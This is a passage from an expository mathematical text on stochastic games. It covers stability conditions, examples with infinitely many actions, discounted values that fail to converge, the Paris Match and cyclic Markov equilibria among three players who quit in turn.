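With the long-run average payoff, a new difficulty is that play can keep moving to new states forever. Stability conditions rule this out. A simple one is that, for some state z₀ and some δ > 0, play moves to z₀ with probability at least δ at every stage, whatever the players do. Suppose this condition holds, payoffs are bounded and both players have finitely many actions.

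We can subtract δ from the probability of moving to z₀ in every state. The remaining numbers p′ add up to 1−δ, so by Shapley's contraction argument the equation

w(z) = val[ r(z, i, j) + Σ p′(z′ | z, i, j)·w(z′) ]

has exactly one bounded solution. If we write g for δ·w(z₀), this becomes the λ-free equation of the section on discounting, with w in place of v. If player 1 plays optimally in these matrix games, his expected total over n stages is at least n·g minus twice the largest absolute value of w. His average therefore tends to at least g, and player 2 can hold him to g in the same way. Both players have optimal stationary strategies, as in a finite unichain game. Weaker stability conditions require only that play tends to drift back towards a small set of states.

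### Infinitely many actions

With infinitely many actions, stationary play can fail even for a single player who has a choice in only one state. In an example that Kiefer and colleagues discuss, a player wants to avoid a trap, and his action aᵢ leads into it with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹, for i = 0, 1, 2, …. If he uses the same mixed action at every stage, he eventually falls into the trap. If he has a clock, he can play a₇, then a₈, then a₉ and so on, and avoid the trap forever with probability at least 1 − 1/128.

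If player 2 has infinitely many actions, player 1 may have to remember which one player 2 chose. Suppose player 2 first chooses a fraction q strictly between 1/2 and 1. With probability q the players then play the hide-or-run game, and otherwise player 1 loses. The value is 1/2, because player 2 can choose q as close to 1/2 as he likes. Player 1 can secure exactly 1/2 by running with probability q − 1/2 at each stage, since he then wins with probability at least

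q·(1 − (q − 1/2)) ≥ 1/2.

If he forgets q and always runs with the same probability x, player 2 chooses q so close to 1/2 that q(1−x) is below 1/2, and then throws. Knowing the stage number doesn't help, because it contains no information about q.

Finite memory can be useless. Kiefer and colleagues add a state u to the turn-based game on the numbers. In u, player 2 chooses any number as the starting state, and play returns to u whenever player 1 would have lost. If player 1 remembers the number, he can play a strategy designed for it, which wins with probability at least 1/4 within a fixed number of stages. If he has not won by then, he stops with certainty, which either wins or returns play to u for another attempt. He therefore wins with probability 1. Against a stationary strategy, player 2 chooses numbers so far out that player 1 wins with probability at most ε/2 after the first visit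 to u, ε/4 after the second, and so on, so his total probability of winning is at most ε.

If player 2 can also delay play for as long as he likes before each move, a clock doesn't help player 1 either. Kiefer and colleagues construct a more elaborate game in which every strategy that relies on a clock and a finite private memory is useless, although player 1 can win with probability 1 from every state.

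### Discounted values that never settle

All these games have a value, and the difficulty is reaching it. Renault describes a game of perfect information, adapted from an example by Ziliotto, whose value does not converge as the players become more patient. The game has four states. Two of them, 0* and 1*, are absorbing and pay 0 and 1 respectively. In state A, which pays 0, player 1 chooses a number α. Play then moves to state B with probability α, moves to 0* with probability α², and otherwise stays in A. In state B, which pays 1, player 2 chooses a number β. Play then moves to A with probability β, moves to 1* with probability β², and otherwise stays in B. Player 2 may choose any number from 0 to 1/2, but player 1 may choose only 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on.

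Each player wants to leave his own state but risks a bad ending when he tries. Let x and y be the discounted values from A and B, and d = y − x. For small λ, the Shapley equations are approximately

λx = max over α of (αd − α²x) and λ(1−y) = max over β of (βd − β²(1−y)).

As λ goes to 0, the difference d tends to 0, so x and y are both close to some number v. The second equation gives β ≈ √λ and d ≈ 2(1−v)√λ. If player 1 chooses α = c√λ, the first equation then gives

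v = 2c/(1+c)².

This is largest at c = 1, where v = 1/2. When λ = 1/2¹⁶, Player 1 can choose α = √λ = 1/256. When λ = 1/2¹⁸, √λ is 1/512, which is not available, and his nearest options, half and twice that, both give v = 4/9. At λ = 1/2²⁰ he can choose √λ again. The value therefore switches between about 1/2 and about 4/9 each time we divide λ by 4, so it does not converge as λ goes to 0.

In the finite proof, there are finitely many pairs of pure stationary strategies, so one pair is optimal for all λ below some λ₀. Here the payoff of each pair still converges as λ goes to 0, but there are infinitely many pairs, and player 1 has to keep changing his choice. The discounted values do not converge, as they would if both players had uniformly ε-optimal strategies for every ε, so at least one player lacks such strategies for some ε.

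Stationary strategies are especially weak in the long-run average. If player 1 always plays α = 1/256, player 2 can reply with a β a hundred times smaller. Play then ends at 0 with probability about 99 percent from either state, because player 1 tries to leave his state more readily than player 2 does. With an even smaller β, player 2 can bring player 1's payoff arbitrarily close to 0.

Infinitely many actions do not always cause this problem. Renault mentions a theorem of Bolte, Gaubert and Vigeral that the values converge in games with finitely many states if the action sets, payoffs and transitions can be described by polynomial inequalities of a suitable kind. Player 1's infinite list of separate numbers has no such description, unlike the interval from 0 to 1/2.

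### When the players' interests are not opposed

With more than two players, or with two whose payoffs don't add up to zero, a game no longer has a single value. Game theorists look instead for an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody gains by changing only their own. In an ε-equilibrium, nobody gains more than ε by doing so.

Neyman credits Fink and Takahashi with proving independently in 1964 that discounted games have equilibria, and in finite games these can be stationary. Shapley's contraction argument doesn't carry over because a one-stage game between players whose interests are not opposed can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so no single number can replace val. The proof instead uses a fixed-point theorem that gives existence but not uniqueness.

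For the average payoff, Rogers found stationary equilibria in unichain games, and Sobel proved a similar result in 1971. The limit argument for zero-sum unichain games works here too.

Even a discounted game can lack a stationary equilibrium if it has a continuum of states. Levy published two examples in 2013, but one contained an error, and he and McLennan replaced it with a new example in a 2015 corrigendum.

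### The Paris Match

Sorin's variation on the Big Match, known as the Paris Match, shows what goes wrong outside unichain games. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0, play goes on | 0, 1, play goes on |
| Bottom | 0, 2 for ever | 1, 0 for ever |

In the stationary equilibrium of the discounted game, player 1 plays Bottom with probability λ/(2+λ) and player 2 plays each action with probability 1/2. For every λ, the payoffs are 1/2 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2.

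For the long-run average, no pair of stationary or Markov strategies is an ε-equilibrium when ε is small. Suppose player 1 uses a Markov strategy that ever plays Bottom with probability P. Player 2 can play Left until the remaining chance of Bottom is nearly zero and Right from then on, which earns him almost 2P + (1−P) = 1+P. To earn that much, he must almost always be playing Left when player 1 plays Bottom, and must almost always play Right in the long run if player 1 never plays Bottom. Either way, player 1 gets almost nothing. Player 1 would therefore gain by switching to the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy, which secures him nearly 1/2.

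The long-run equilibrium payoffs are also far from the discounted ones. Player 1 can secure almost 1/2, and player 2 can secure 2/3 by playing Left with probability 1/3. While play goes on, the two payoffs add up to only 1 per stage, which is less than the players can secure together. In equilibrium, play must therefore almost certainly end. The payoffs are then a mixture of (0, 2) and (1, 0), so they have the form (a, 2−2a), with a between 1/2 and 2/3. The discounted payoffs (1/2, 2/3) do not have this form. Vieille, in *Two-Player Stochastic Games I*, credits Sorin with discovering that the two sets of payoffs can be disjoint.

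Players can reach such a payoff with memory. For a = 0.6, player 2 plays Left with probability 0.4, and player 1 plays Bottom with a tiny probability at each stage. Player 2 wants to play Left every time and collect 2, so player 1 counts how often player 2 plays Left. If the share moves too far from 0.4, player 1 switches to a strategy that holds player 2 to about 2/3. The chance of Bottom is so small that player 1 almost always notices a deviation before Bottom is played. Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has equilibria of this uniform kind, which work in all sufficiently long games. His proof uses such statistical tests and relies on the theorem of Mertens and Neyman for the punishments.

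### Three players who take turns

In zero-sum recursive games, both players have ε-optimal stationary strategies. Thuijsman notes that stationary ε-equilibria also exist in two-player non-zero-sum recursive absorbing games, but can fail to exist with a third player or with several non-absorbing states.

Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze found the three-player example in *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997). At each stage every player continues or quits. If all continue, everyone receives 0 and play goes on. Otherwise play ends, and the players receive a fixed payoff forever:

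| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the players quit with fixed probabilities x, y and z, all above 0. Player 1 must then be equally happy to quit and to continue. Quitting gives him 1−z. If he never quits, he gets (3z − 2yz)/(y + z − yz). The two are equal only if

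y = (2z + z²)/(1 + z²),

which is larger than z. So player 2 must quit more often than player 3. The payoffs treat the players alike in a circle, so player 3 must also quit more often than player 1, and player 1 more often than player 2, which is impossible. If some player never quits, another player gains by changing his strategy, so no stationary equilibrium exists. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze prove that there are no stationary ε-equilibria for small ε either.

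The players can instead choose their actions according to the stage number. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at stages 1, 4, 7 and so on, player 2 at stages 2, 5, 8 and so on, and player 3 at stages 3, 6, 9 and so on. Their expected payoffs at the start are 1, 2 and 1, respectively. Player 1 gets 1 if he quits at the first stage, and also expects 1 if he continues, because he is then last in the order. Quitting at the first stage would give player 2 only 1/2 on average and player 3 an average of 1, so neither gains by it. All equilibria of this game are cyclic Markov strategies.

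### Uniform equilibrium with three or more players

According to Neyman, it was still unknown in July 2026 whether every finite game with three or more players has uniform ε-equilibria, even if players can use any kind of strategy. Such equilibria exist in games of perfect information and, by a 1999 theorem of Solan, in three-player absorbing games. Solan and Vieille showed in 2002 that a weaker form of equilibrium always exists, in which a mediator sends the players private signals during the game.

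Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, settle a further class of games with any number of players. These games pay everyone 0 until play ends, and then a positive amount. The theorem applies if, roughly, the players can always reach a situation in which play ends only when at least two of them change their actions together. For example, two players may each choose Wait or Go, with play ending only if both choose Go. The strategies consist of blocks of stationary play with statistical tests and punishments. The theorem does not cover games like the one with three quitters, because any single player can end play in them.

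*Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) studies a related class, in which each player decides when to stop and the payoffs depend on who stops first and on random events that all players observe. The paper proves that every three-player game of this kind has an ε-equilibrium. The same holds with more players if the shared observations always contain enough further randomness, such as a fair coin toss at every stage, which the players can use to coordinate who stops. As of November 2026, it was unknown whether stopping games with four or more players always have an ε-equilibrium without this condition.
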